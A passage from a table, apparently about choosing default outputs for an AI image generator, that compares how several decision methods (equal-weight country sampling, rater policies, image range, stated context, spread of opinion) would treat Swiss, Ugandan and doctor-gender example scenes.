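| Worldwide sample, equal weight per country | Probably stays, as Switzerland has one vote in about 190 | Probably wins, as Uganda also has one vote in about 190 | Japan and Latvia count equally |
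| Trained raters with a written policy | Stays under a ban on demeaning images; loses under a ban on clichés | Depends on whether the policy treats such scenes as demeaning | Depends on the target in the policy, such as an equal split |
| Range of images | Appears beside city and office scenes | Appears beside streets, offices and markets, if it counts as reasonable | Appears beside female doctors |
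| Stated context | Appears when the user asks for the Alps | Appears for a rural prompt, not for an office in Kampala | Follows any sex or country in the prompt; otherwise needs a default |
| Spread of opinion | Appears as often as the chosen population prefers it | 20% of images with in-region raters, 70% with others | Appears as often as the chosen population prefers it |
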